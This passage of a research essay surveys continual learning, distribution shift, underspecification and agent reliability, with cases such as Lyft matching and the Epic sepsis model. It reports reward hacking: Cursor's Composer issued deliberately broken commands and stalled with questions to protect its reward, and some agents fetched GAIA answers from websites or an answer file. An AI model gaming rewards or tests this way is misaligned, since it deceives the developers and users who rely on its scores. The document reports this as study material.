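The broadest measurement of decay is now four years old. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) collected five dated datasets, including satellite images, hospital records and news headlines, then trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones. Performance was on average 20% lower on the later data than on held-out data from the training years. One task was to tell the gender of American high school students from yearbook portraits. A model trained on portraits from before 1970 got 97.99% right on held-out portraits from that period, but only 79.50% on later ones, after fashions had changed.

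Yao and colleagues admitted only datasets on which performance fell substantially, so the 20% doesn't estimate how fast a typical model decays. It does show that ordinary social change can reduce performance this much. They also tested 13 training methods, including four from continual learning, which can protect old knowledge without predicting what will change next. None of the 13 closed the gap or improved much on standard training, even when the researchers updated the models at each date and tested them on the next few.

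More recent industrial work supports updating, though the evidence is narrower. Chip factories use models to estimate a silicon wafer's properties from production data instead of measuring them. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) documents drift in real factory data and tests a model with a stable core and two small add-ons that adapt after every wafer. The model had the best average rank among the fixed and updating methods on two datasets, but an average rank doesn't show how large the advantage was.

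Retraining only when it is worthwhile is a middle course between freezing a model and letting it learn continually. In *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, Katz (2026) uses the term "learning debt" for the gap between the deployed model and one that had learned from all the evidence so far. An operator should retrain once the expected loss from keeping the stale model exceeds the cost of a new training run. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) treats the decision as a choice among the three responses in its title.

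Deciding when to retrain is difficult. *Real-time optimization with online learning for pressure swing adsorption* (2026), which concerns an industrial process for separating gases, points out that if an operator waits for a violation before retraining, the plant runs outside its specification while the new data come in. If conditions worsen slowly, the violation may not appear for many cycles. The paper therefore proposes a trigger that adds up small unfavourable deviations without letting good cycles offset them.

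Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining is a form of continual adaptation when the system itself decides when to retrain. They object to leaving that decision to people, who may act late or in the wrong direction. On this reading, the practical dispute is about who decides on updates and how often they happen, since few operators would defend never updating.

### Systems that update in use

One of the clearest examples is Tab, a feature of the Cursor code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) describe a simplified version of its training, in which an accepted suggestion gets a reward of 0.75, a rejected one gets −0.25, and showing nothing gets 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p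 − 0.25. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%.

Cursor's training method needs data from the current version of the model, so the company has to release each new version to users before it can compute the next update. One cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes and the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), with fewer interruptions.

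Lyft, the ride-hailing company, uses continual learning to match drivers with riders. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a program that estimates how much an available driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 a.m. goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the estimate for that start is $225. After each trip, the program moves its estimate V a small step, of size α, towards what happened. Leaving out a discount for later earnings, the rule is

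new V(start) = V(start) + α [fare + V(destination) − V(start)].

Suppose a $20 trip takes a driver from Oakland to a place where estimated long-run earnings are $215, and α is 0.1. The Oakland estimate rises from $225 to 225 + 0.1 × (20 + 215 − 225), or $226. Every few seconds, the system chooses the set of matches that adds the most to long-run earnings. During New Year's week in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the estimates climbed above the previous week's and then fell back.

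Lyft tested the new method by switching it on and off by time slot in each region, at random but in balanced pairs, and threw out the data around each switch. It couldn't test the method by giving it to half its riders, because both halves would have drawn on the same drivers. In these "switchback" experiments, the number of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated internally that the change was worth more than $30 million a year in revenue.

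Both are real gains from systems that learned in use, but the comparisons don't show how much of each gain came from the learning. Cursor compared its new model with the previous one, and Lyft compared its new method with the old matching algorithm, but neither company reports a test against a frozen copy of the new system. Some of Lyft's gain may have come just from taking drivers' future earnings into account, which a program that updated its estimates once a week could also do.

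*CARE* (2026) describes a newer case, a customer-service agent for food delivery whose developers updated it in production and did compare each version with the incumbent system over the same period. In the last reported comparison by type of complaint, customer satisfaction with the new version was 5.87 points higher than with the incumbent for food quality and 4.33 higher for late deliveries, but 3.29 lower for refunds and compensation. Each type had few ratings, so these differences are only indicative. Replacing the incumbent completely would cut the cost per service order by 70.5%.

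The successes have three things in common. Feedback comes quickly, since Cursor knows almost at once whether a programmer accepted a suggestion and Lyft knows soon afterwards how a match turned out. A single error does little harm, causing at worst a distraction or a longer wait for a car. And the reward is something the company can count. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions often don't hold. A robot vacuum cleaner gets constant feedback in an instrumented factory but very little in a home, and a worn sensor can corrupt the data it learns from. A hospital that predicts five-year survival has to wait five years to find out whether it was right.

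Lyft also tightly limited what could change. Its learner adjusts a table of earnings estimates, while the procedure that uses them to make matches stays fixed. Azagirre and colleagues decided against deep neural networks, the many-layered kind behind most modern AI, because they weren't transparent enough for such a critical component.

### When old knowledge helps and when it hinders

A system that keeps learning may forget what it learned before. Continual learning research has mostly treated forgetting as damage, and measures such as backward transfer penalise it. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, argue that this is right only if the future resembles the past. They compare two learners with the same computing budget per update. The retaining learner trains on a mixture of all the data so far. The resetting learner starts afresh whenever the task changes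 and trains only on current data. The paper scores both learners on cumulative performance, which includes errors made while learning a task.

The retaining learner usually starts each task with an advantage, but it may end up with a compromise between old and new tasks that suits the current one less well. If δ is a learner's average extra error on a task while it is still catching up, and I is the retaining learner's disadvantage once both have finished learning, then

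benefit of retaining = (δ of resetting learner − δ of retaining learner) − I.

The head start matters less as the task goes on, while I stays the same. When I is positive, the break-even task length is the difference in total catching-up error divided by I. Suppose the resetting learner accumulates 300 units of extra error while catching up, the retaining learner accumulates 60, and I is 0.08 units per step. The break-even length is then 240/0.08 = 3,000 steps, so retaining leads to less total error on shorter tasks and more on longer ones.

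| Benchmark | Resetting learner | Retaining learner | Benefit of retaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR: photographs that change gradually over 2004–2014 | 46.5% | 68.1% | +21.6 points |
| MD5: five unrelated classification datasets | 47.0% | 43.0% | −4.0 points |
| MT10: ten simulated robot tasks | 51.4% | 27.4% | −24.0 points |

Old knowledge helped a great deal when the classes stayed the same and their appearance changed gradually, but it interfered with learning when each task was a new kind of problem. On CLEAR, the benefit fell from 21.6 points to 10 as Lanzillota and colleagues increased the training time per task from 3,000 steps to 12,000, but it stayed positive because *I* was close to zero.

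Both learners kept updating throughout, so the experiments address what a system should retain but leave open whether it should keep learning at all. They weaken the assumption that a method that forgets less is better in every environment. The theory assumes that the learner has information about when a task has changed, which many deployed systems lack. Lanzillota and colleagues limit their claims to average performance. A medical system that must still recognise a disease after years without a case has to retain that ability regardless of the effect on average performance.

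### Loss of plasticity

The main technical objection to endless learning is that standard neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this from catastrophic forgetting, because a network that has lost plasticity learns new material poorly even with plenty of examples.

To show this, they turned ImageNet into a long sequence of small tasks, each requiring a network to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks didn't get harder, so any decline had to come from the network. Early on, networks reached up to 88% accuracy. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

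A second experiment added classes from another image collection, CIFAR-100, five at a time, and kept all the old examples available so that forgetting wouldn't interfere. At first, the network that learned step by step did better than one trained from scratch on the same classes. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and with all 100 it was 5% less accurate. In a third experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. The floor's friction stayed constant in this run, so a change in the environment didn't cause the collapse.

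Many of the networks' units, the small elements that compute a network's output, had almost stopped responding to any input. Others had become near copies of each other, and in several experiments the weights had grown steadily larger. A network's random starting weights give it a wide variety of units, but ordinary training reduces this variety and never restores it. Some popular techniques, including the Adam optimizer and dropout, made the problem worse.

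To maintain plasticity, Dohare and colleagues propose continual backpropagation, which restarts a few little-used units during training. It scores each unit by how strongly the unit responds and how much weight later units give to its output, averaged over recent steps. It then gives the lowest-scoring unit new random input weights. Its output weights start at zero so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does, and it can't be restarted again until it has had time to become useful. In the last layer of the CIFAR-100 network, this method replaced about one unit every 200 updates, and it eliminated the loss of plasticity. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

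These experiments used networks far smaller than today's language models, because the same study on large models would have cost too much. Two years later, Behdin and colleagues list plasticity among the challenges for continual learning algorithms, and Lanzillota and colleagues reset their second learner between tasks partly to avoid losing plasticity. Behdin and colleagues reply that the environment demands continual learning whatever the weaknesses of neural networks. Their reasoning is fair, but an operator still has to use a particular method. The rusting pendulum of Behdin and colleagues and Lyft's matching system both use simple linear estimates instead of deep networks, so neither tests whether a deep network can keep learning for years.

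### Whether learning is enough

The big world argument shows that where conditions drift, performance will fall unless the system or the people who maintain it keep learning. It doesn't show that learning makes a system reliable, and the reports from working systems describe several ways a system that learns can still be unreliable.

A learner improves whatever its reward measures, which may not be what users want. After Tab, Cursor applied a similar method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, and can now release an updated version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies in a live comparison. But Composer also learned to issue deliberately broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those cases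 instead of penalising them. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's staff noticed the drop in editing through monitoring and changed the reward. They argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in simulations. In this case, though, people had to recognise the behaviour as a failure after Composer had learned that it improved its reward.

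What a system stores also matters. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) tests an agent that answers questions about company data and writes down definitions and reporting conventions as it learns them. This memory raised its accuracy on new questions from 13.7% to 36.3%. Without the check on what could enter the memory, the agent stored more, but its accuracy was only 19.9%.

The same kind of experience can also help one model and harm another. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares research agents that carry experience from one task to the next with agents that start afresh. Carrying experience over cut the share of failed attempts from 30.7% to 7.7% for a Claude Sonnet model, but raised it from 1.7% to 8.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *ContinualDrive* (2026) found that updates can also leave a driving system worse than before. Each update also weakens the evidence from earlier tests,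 which *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls "loss of certification".

A system can also learn from feedback about a failure only after the failure has happened. Suppose one case in 100,000 triggers a serious error. At Cursor's 400 million requests a day, such a case would occur about 4,000 times daily, and the system could learn from it within hours. In a hospital ward with ten cases a day, one would occur about every 27 years. The ward's system could learn continually for its whole working life without receiving any feedback on this error, so the staff would have to find it some other way.

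## The view that reliability requires knowing when and why a system fails

Some researchers want people to find out where a system fails before they rely on it, because on a hospital ward decades could pass before the system encounters a serious error and learns from it. They accept that high benchmark scores and continued learning are useful, but an operator can't tell from either which cases to keep away from the system.

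### A map, a guarantee or a mechanism

People who ask to understand a system's limitations may want any of three things.

A failure map records the conditions in which a system fails and what happens when it does. Each entry describes a failure mode, a distinct way of failing together with the conditions that cause it. The map also marks an operating envelope, the range of conditions in which someone claims the system works. For the roadside detector that had learned a game engine's texture, a useful entry would be "misses roadsides that don't have the engine's texture".

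A guarantee is a mathematical limit on the error that holds as long as the environment changes only in a stated way. An example is the bound Miller and colleagues proved for shifts in a random direction.

Knowledge of the mechanism is an account of how a network's weights turn an input into an output.

The argument for understanding limitations first depends mainly on the failure map. It also assumes a link between the conditions in the tests and the conditions in use, though this assumption is seldom precise enough for a theorem. It doesn't require knowledge of the system's internal mechanism, because "why a system fails" here means the feature of the situation that causes the failure, and testers can often find that without examining the mechanism. For example, if they paste a bird from a forest photograph into a street scene and the system's label changes, the background affects the answer.

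*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) lists more than 60 kinds of error made by language-model agents, drawn from 27 papers, and groups them into six clusters, such as faulty tool calls, poor planning and decline over long tasks. Some entries identify a condition that an operator can act on. When a user left out a detail that a tool required, models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking. Web agents that completed 40–50% of short tasks completed fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a long history of earlier interaction. Other entries only describe what went wrong. Much of the data comes from models since replaced, so the clusters don't describe any current agent, but they are a good list of conditions to test.

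### Models with the same score

The first step in the argument is that held-out scores can't distinguish between models that differ only outside the test. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat a training pipeline as a procedure that takes data from a distribution P and returns a model f from some class F. Developers judge f by its risk, the loss they expect on new data from P:

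R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P,

where ℓ measures how wrong an output is. F* is the set of models that the pipeline could return with almost equally low risk. A pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many models, and this matters when they behave differently on data from outside P. A held-out test only estimates R(f), so it can't separate the members of F*, and arbitrary details of training determine which one the developer gets.

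Models that fit the same data can make very different predictions, even with only two unknowns. In a standard model of epidemics, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts can determine only that difference. It is 0.3 when β is 1.3 and D is 1, and also when β is 0.4 and D is 10. Both versions fit the early data, but the share of the population infected at the peak is about 3% in the first and 40% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues produced widely different forecasts just by changing the computer's starting guess for D.

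When a pipeline is underspecified, retraining it on the same data can produce a different defect each time. This differs from the more familiar problem of training data in which relying on the wrong feature improves predictions. One skin-cancer model relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink did help to predict cancer in that dataset, so retraining on the same data would produce the same defect.

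D'Amour and colleagues used this difference to test for underspecification. They trained the same model design on the same data many times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes arbitrary details such as a network's starting weights. They checked that the models had nearly equal held-out scores and then ran stress tests, which check one required behaviour under chosen conditions instead of average performance. A stress test can score groups of cases separately, use shifted data, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. If the models differed much more on a stress test than on held-out data, the training pipeline had not determined that behaviour, and it depended on the seed.

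They applied this to 50 copies of the standard ResNet-50 image classifier and 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had first been trained on far more pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of each model's copies, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
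| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Objects in unusual settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much as on ordinary ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 95% of copies would score between 15% and 25%. A copy's held-out score did little to predict its score on the corrupted images. But BiT's 36-point lead on pixelated images is much larger than the spread within either design, so held-out scores were still a good guide to which design was better. This fits with accuracy on the line, which compares models of very different quality. The held-out score failed at the narrower task of choosing among copies that all scored about the same.

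The medical results matter more for safety, though they come from fewer models. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera they hadn't seen in training than on the standard test, a difference chance would rarely produce (p = 0.007). Two copies gave similarly accurate probabilities for the four familiar camera types but behaved quite differently on the fifth. A clinic with the fifth type couldn't have told from the standard test which copy it had bought. The evidence from a skin-condition model was weaker, since its copies seemed to vary more than chance would explain on one skin type (p = 0.03), but the extra variation on another could have been noise.

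They found the same pattern in language. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. Every version's ratings correlated strongly with human ratings (0.87 to 0.90). They then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other jobs. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so some versions relied on gender stereotypes much more than others did.

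Retraining reveals only some of the alternatives. If every copy has the same defect, it will go unnoticed because their scores will agree. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) searched for alternatives more directly by training several models together and penalising any two that responded to the same features of an input. In one task, three models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures while relying on different parts of each picture. They conclude that ordinary validation scores can't identify the best model for shifted data without further assumptions. Someone who knows the task may be able to supply such an assumption. For example, a bird classifier should rely on shape and ignore the background, while a traffic sign classifier can reasonably prioritise colour over shape.

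*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) found a similar gap between a test and the behaviour it is supposed to represent, in experiments on reducing misbehaviour in older versions of Anthropic's Claude models. Training directly on cases like those in one test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the test would have counted the training as a success. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, a different task from the test, reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero. This isn't underspecification in the strict sense, because the models had different training data.

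### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The second step concerns what anyone can infer about a new environment from an old one. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, answer this for classifiers that make yes-or-no decisions. They call the environment that supplied the labelled data the source, S, and the new one the target, T. For any classifier h in a class H,

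ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

- ε_T(h) is the target error, the probability that h is wrong in the new environment.
- ε_S(h) is the source error, which an ordinary held-out test estimates.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the environments. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of inputs, and this share may differ between S and T. The divergence is twice the largest such difference over all pairs.
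- λ is the joint error, the smallest total of source error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. In the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. By the definition of divergence, their rate of disagreement is at most ½ d(S, T) higher in the target than in the source. In the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). The source and target errors of h* sum to λ, so adding these terms gives the bound.

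Suppose a spam filter errs on 2% of its old users' email, half the divergence for a new user is 5%, and λ is 3%. The filter then errs on at most 10% of the new user's email. Developers measure the 2% on held-out email. They can estimate the divergence from unlabelled messages by training classifiers to tell the old users' email from the new user's, since better classification indicates a larger divergence. Estimating from a sample adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the sample grows.

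Nobody can estimate λ in this way, because it includes the error rate in the target, which can't be measured without the correct target labels. In a textbook example, every cat is relabelled a dog and every dog a cat. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of pictures in the old environment. If the new environment is the same, λ is at most 4%. If the labels have been swapped, any classifier that is right about a picture in one environment is wrong about it in the other, so every classifier's two errors add up to 100%, and λ is 100%. The pictures, the source error and the divergence are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the pictures and the old labels could show which case applies.

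Other bounds have the same gap. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) finds that a "nonestimable" term appears to be inevitable in results of this form. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) argues that λ is usually impractical to compute and often makes the bound very loose. It replaces λ with a measure of how much the correct labelling rules differ between the two environments, but that also requires target labels. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) states that without target labels nobody can estimate which classifier would be best in the target environment.

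The bound is only an upper limit, so a high value doesn't show that a system will fail. Ben-David and colleagues expect correct labels to differ little between environments in practice. Most people agree about most spam, for example, and a tumour in one hospital would usually count as a tumour in another. The theorem doesn't favour any of the three views. People who trust benchmark scores assume that future shifts will resemble those in the tests, and people who run failure tests in a laboratory make the same kind of assumption. But people who want failure maps ask for the assumption in writing, so that someone who knows the new environment can challenge it.

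A few labels from the new environment help a lot. Ben-David and colleagues also study a learner that minimizes a weighted average of its error on many source examples and its error on a few target examples. The best weight depends on the divergence between source and target and on the size of each sample. A new email user who marks some messages as spam provides the information that unlabelled messages lack, but only about the kinds of message that have already arrived.

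### Failing rarely and failing predictably

The third step is that knowing which cases will fail helps an operator, even when the overall error rate stays the same. The agent that always solved the same eight tasks out of ten had this advantage over the erratic one, and it can be large. If a system fails 100 of 1,000 tasks and all the failures are among 150 tasks of a recognisable kind, such as refunds for group bookings, a person can prevent every failure by taking over those 150. If the failures are scattered at random, taking over 150 tasks prevents only about 15.

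Rabanser and colleagues drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power and other industries to divide reliability into four dimensions, which they measure with twelve metrics:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same outcome, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task.
- Robustness is how much of its normal accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions.
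- Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results. One metric is calibration, which is high if an agent that states 80% confidence succeeds about 80% of the time. Another is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure.
- Safety combines how often an agent breaks rules, such as checking a customer's identity, with how serious the violations are.

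They ran each task five times, tried five rewordings of each instruction, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. The general assistant tasks came from a benchmark called GAIA, and the customer service simulation from τ-bench. The 15 models were:

- OpenAI: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.2 at two settings, o1, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4 Turbo
- Google: Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the Pro and Flash versions of Gemini 2.5
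- Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, and the Haiku versions of Claude 3.5 and Claude 3

Two of the Princeton team's results pages, *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.5*, let readers compare an early model with one of the newest on τ-bench.

| Measure on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 79.5% |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.97 |
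| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Combined reliability | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Safety (scored separately) | 0.55 | 0.96 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled, but consistency rose by only 0.10. Robustness stayed near its maximum, partly because it is the ratio of the success rate under disturbed conditions to the success rate under normal ones. An agent that rarely succeeds can therefore still get the maximum score if disturbances don't lower its success rate.

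The rise in predictability is weak evidence that newer agents have a much better idea of when they will fail, because greater accuracy alone can raise the score. The score is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that claimed 90% confidence on every task would score 0.35 at 20.5% accuracy and 0.83 at 79.5% accuracy, close to the two figures in the table, even though it would state the same confidence whether it succeeded or failed. Discrimination is the better measure here because that agent would score only 0.5, the same as guessing. Discrimination did improve, from 0.41 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.72 for GPT-5.5, but a user who relied on GPT-5.5's stated confidence would still miss many failures.

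On GAIA, discrimination barely improved across the models and got worse in some of the newest. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists accuracies from 12.9% to 79.2%, but combined reliability scores only from 0.69 to 0.85. GPT-5.5 had 62.8% accuracy and a combined score of 0.79, while a model with 25.7% accuracy scored 0.82. Few people would prefer the less accurate model, so the combined score is a poor guide for choosing an agent.

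According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the final version of the study corrected the consistency formula, which had scored a task zero unless all of an agent's results on it were the same. The team also found that some agents had gone straight to websites that hosted GAIA's answers, and that an answer file was in a folder that agents could open. After these fixes and the addition of newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't cover the stronger models that all three companies have released since.

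One objection is that models will become reliable once they are accurate enough. Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent, but they point out that current agents are far from this on realistic tasks. Their formula implies that outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², where a is average accuracy. That minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy but 0.96 at 99%, so agents can't be very inconsistent on tasks they have almost mastered. Discrimination has no such minimum, so an agent with 99% accuracy can still give no warning of its failures. Whether that matters depends on how serious the failures are and whether a person checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues therefore want stricter requirements for agents that act alone than for assistants whose suggestions a person reviews.

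### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals adopted illustrates these points. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, built the system, which regularly recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic's documentation reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

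In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised alerts for 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Only 183 of the cases it caught involved patients who hadn't received timely antibiotics, for whom a warning could have made the most difference.

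Epic objected that the researchers hadn't done the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model. If so, the published accuracy depended on that tuning, and hospitals needed to know this. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model to use a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and to rely less on whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Epic also now recommended training the model on each hospital's own patients before use, according to STAT. A model that relies on antibiotic orders can score well by flagging patients whose doctors already suspect an infection, which makes it much less useful as a warning.

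The Michigan results come from one health system, so they don't show how well the model worked elsewhere. The stays also predate the pandemic, so the model performed poorly there without any dramatic change in the world. The developer's figure and the external figure were based on different patients and different ways of deciding who had sepsis and when. Of the three terms in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, hospitals had an estimate of only the source error and had to assume that the other two were small. Wong and colleagues tested that assumption with labelled local records, without needing to know how the model worked.

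### Medicine and unknown mechanisms

The philosopher Alex John London makes the best objection to demanding an understanding of AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Medicine relies on such treatments because careful studies show that they help. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to use treatments that later proved useless or harmful. London therefore thinks it would be a mistake to prefer a less accurate system because people can explain it. Patients would be worse off, and the explanation might be wrong.

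London's argument succeeds against the demand to know how a model works. If an opaque model outperforms a transparent one in sound trials among the patients who will use it, the transparent model's main advantage is that people may more easily predict where it will fail, though they would have to test those predictions too.

The argument doesn't remove the need for a failure map, because a trial's result depends on who took part and how they were treated. Trials often exclude people with other illnesses, and their staff follow a fixed protocol. Anyone who applies the result to other patients assumes they would respond similarly. That assumption is often reasonable for a drug, because the pill's chemistry stays the same and human bodies are alike in many relevant ways from one hospital to the next. A prediction model depends on more local details, such as which tests doctors order, how quickly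 nurses record a temperature, and which camera the clinic bought. These differ between hospitals and can change in a week, so a trial of a model supports conclusions about a narrower range of conditions than a drug trial usually does.

London's own proposal allows for much of this. It would have regulators limit machine learning systems to the specific tasks for which studies have confirmed their accuracy and reliability, which amounts to an operating envelope. The remaining disagreement is about how detailed the envelope needs to be. Average accuracy on a named task would not have been enough for the eye-disease model, whose copies performed differently only on images from an unfamiliar camera.

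Lithium shows how medicine handles the problem. Doctors don't fully know why it works, but they know that it becomes poisonous at blood levels not far above the useful ones, and that kidney disease, dehydration and some common painkillers can raise the level. They test patients' blood regularly and adjust the dose. Lithium would be too dangerous to prescribe without this detailed knowledge of when and why it causes harm.

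Finding all the conditions under which a treatment fails can take decades. Doctors had used aspirin for about 80 years before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. The drug's good average results did not reveal the danger because very few people who took it were at risk. Health authorities warned parents once the link was clear, without waiting for an explanation.

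## Whether gains on continual learning benchmarks carry over to use

The three views first differ on how useful a better continual learning score is to someone who already has a system in use. People who trust benchmarks expect a method with a higher score to produce better updates. People who want a failure map expect the score not to reflect whatever the designers left out of the test. Researchers have found such omissions since at least 2018, usually by showing that a method can score well without the ability the test was meant to measure.

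### Early doubts about the tests

One popular test, Split MNIST, divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks: telling 0 from 1, then 2 from 3, and so on. Most researchers told the model which pair each test image came from, so a model shown a 1 only had to choose between 0 and 1, even if it would otherwise have called the image a 7. Farquhar and Gal (2018), in *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning*, removed this hint. Two well-known methods that protect the weights important for old tasks then got only the latest pair of digits right. A method that generates imitation examples of old tasks and trains on them remained nearly perfect. With the hint, all the methods had scored about equally well, which hid the first two methods' almost total forgetting of earlier tasks.

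The hint is also unrealistic. If an operator always knew which task a case belonged to, a separate model for each task would usually do better. Farquhar and Gal ask for tests with five properties:

- New tasks resemble old ones closely enough to cause confusion.
- All tasks share the same set of possible answers.
- Nobody tells the model which task it faces.
- The model can't retrain freely on old tasks.
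- There are more than two tasks.

Another popular test, Permuted MNIST, lacks the first property. It scrambles the pixels of every image in a new way for each task, which has been compared to randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover. The scrambled images look so unlike anything the model has seen that it rarely gives a confident answer left over from an old task, as it often would in real situations.

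In 2020 Ameya Prabhu, Philip Torr and Puneet Dokania raised a different doubt with a deliberately crude baseline called GDumb. It stores examples as they arrive, keeping the classes balanced and ignoring the sequence. To make a prediction, it trains a new network from scratch on the stored examples. GDumb matched or beat many purpose-built methods, even on the tests they were designed for. The accuracy scores had not measured whether a method gained anything from learning step by step. An operator with enough storage and computing power to retrain might find GDumb adequate, so the result is stronger evidence against claims about sophisticated methods than against the systems themselves.

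Hasan Hammoud and colleagues found a similar problem in 2023 with online accuracy, which scores a model on the next few examples in a stream before it learns from them. Neighbouring examples often share a label because people upload photographs in batches. If the next label matches the last one 90% of the time, a program that always repeats the last label scores 90% without using the images. They showed that such "blind" classifiers could score very well and that existing methods appeared to exploit the same pattern. They proposed near-future accuracy, which tests the model on examples slightly further ahead, where the run of matching labels has ended and guessing from recent labels no longer gives an advantage.

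Benchmarks can miss other failures because of when they measure performance. At the start of a new task, performance on old tasks can drop sharply and then recover, which researchers call the stability gap. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) lists it separately from catastrophic forgetting because the loss is temporary. Scores taken only at the end of each task don't show the drop. The drop matters mainly for systems that update while people are using them.

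In a 2023 study of "out-of-distribution forgetting", researchers slightly altered the training images of one class. Networks that learned the classes in sequence lost accuracy on that class as they went on to later tasks, and the loss lasted, while a network that learned all the classes together was almost unaffected. A benchmark with uniform images within each class can't reveal this weakness. A hospital could easily encounter it, for instance if most of its early images of one disease came from a single scanner.

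These findings came from laboratory studies of image classifiers. In several cases the critics also supplied a better test, which defenders of benchmarks can fairly count as progress. But the better tests still did not compare an update with the version in service, and operators need that comparison.

### Two driving planners and the version in service

*ContinualDrive* makes that comparison for two driving planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner. A planner receives a map, a route and the positions of nearby road users, and produces a path for the car. The researchers trained the starting version of PlanTF themselves and used the official release of Diffusion Planner. Neither starting version came from a customer's car, so "deployed" here means the version an update has to beat.

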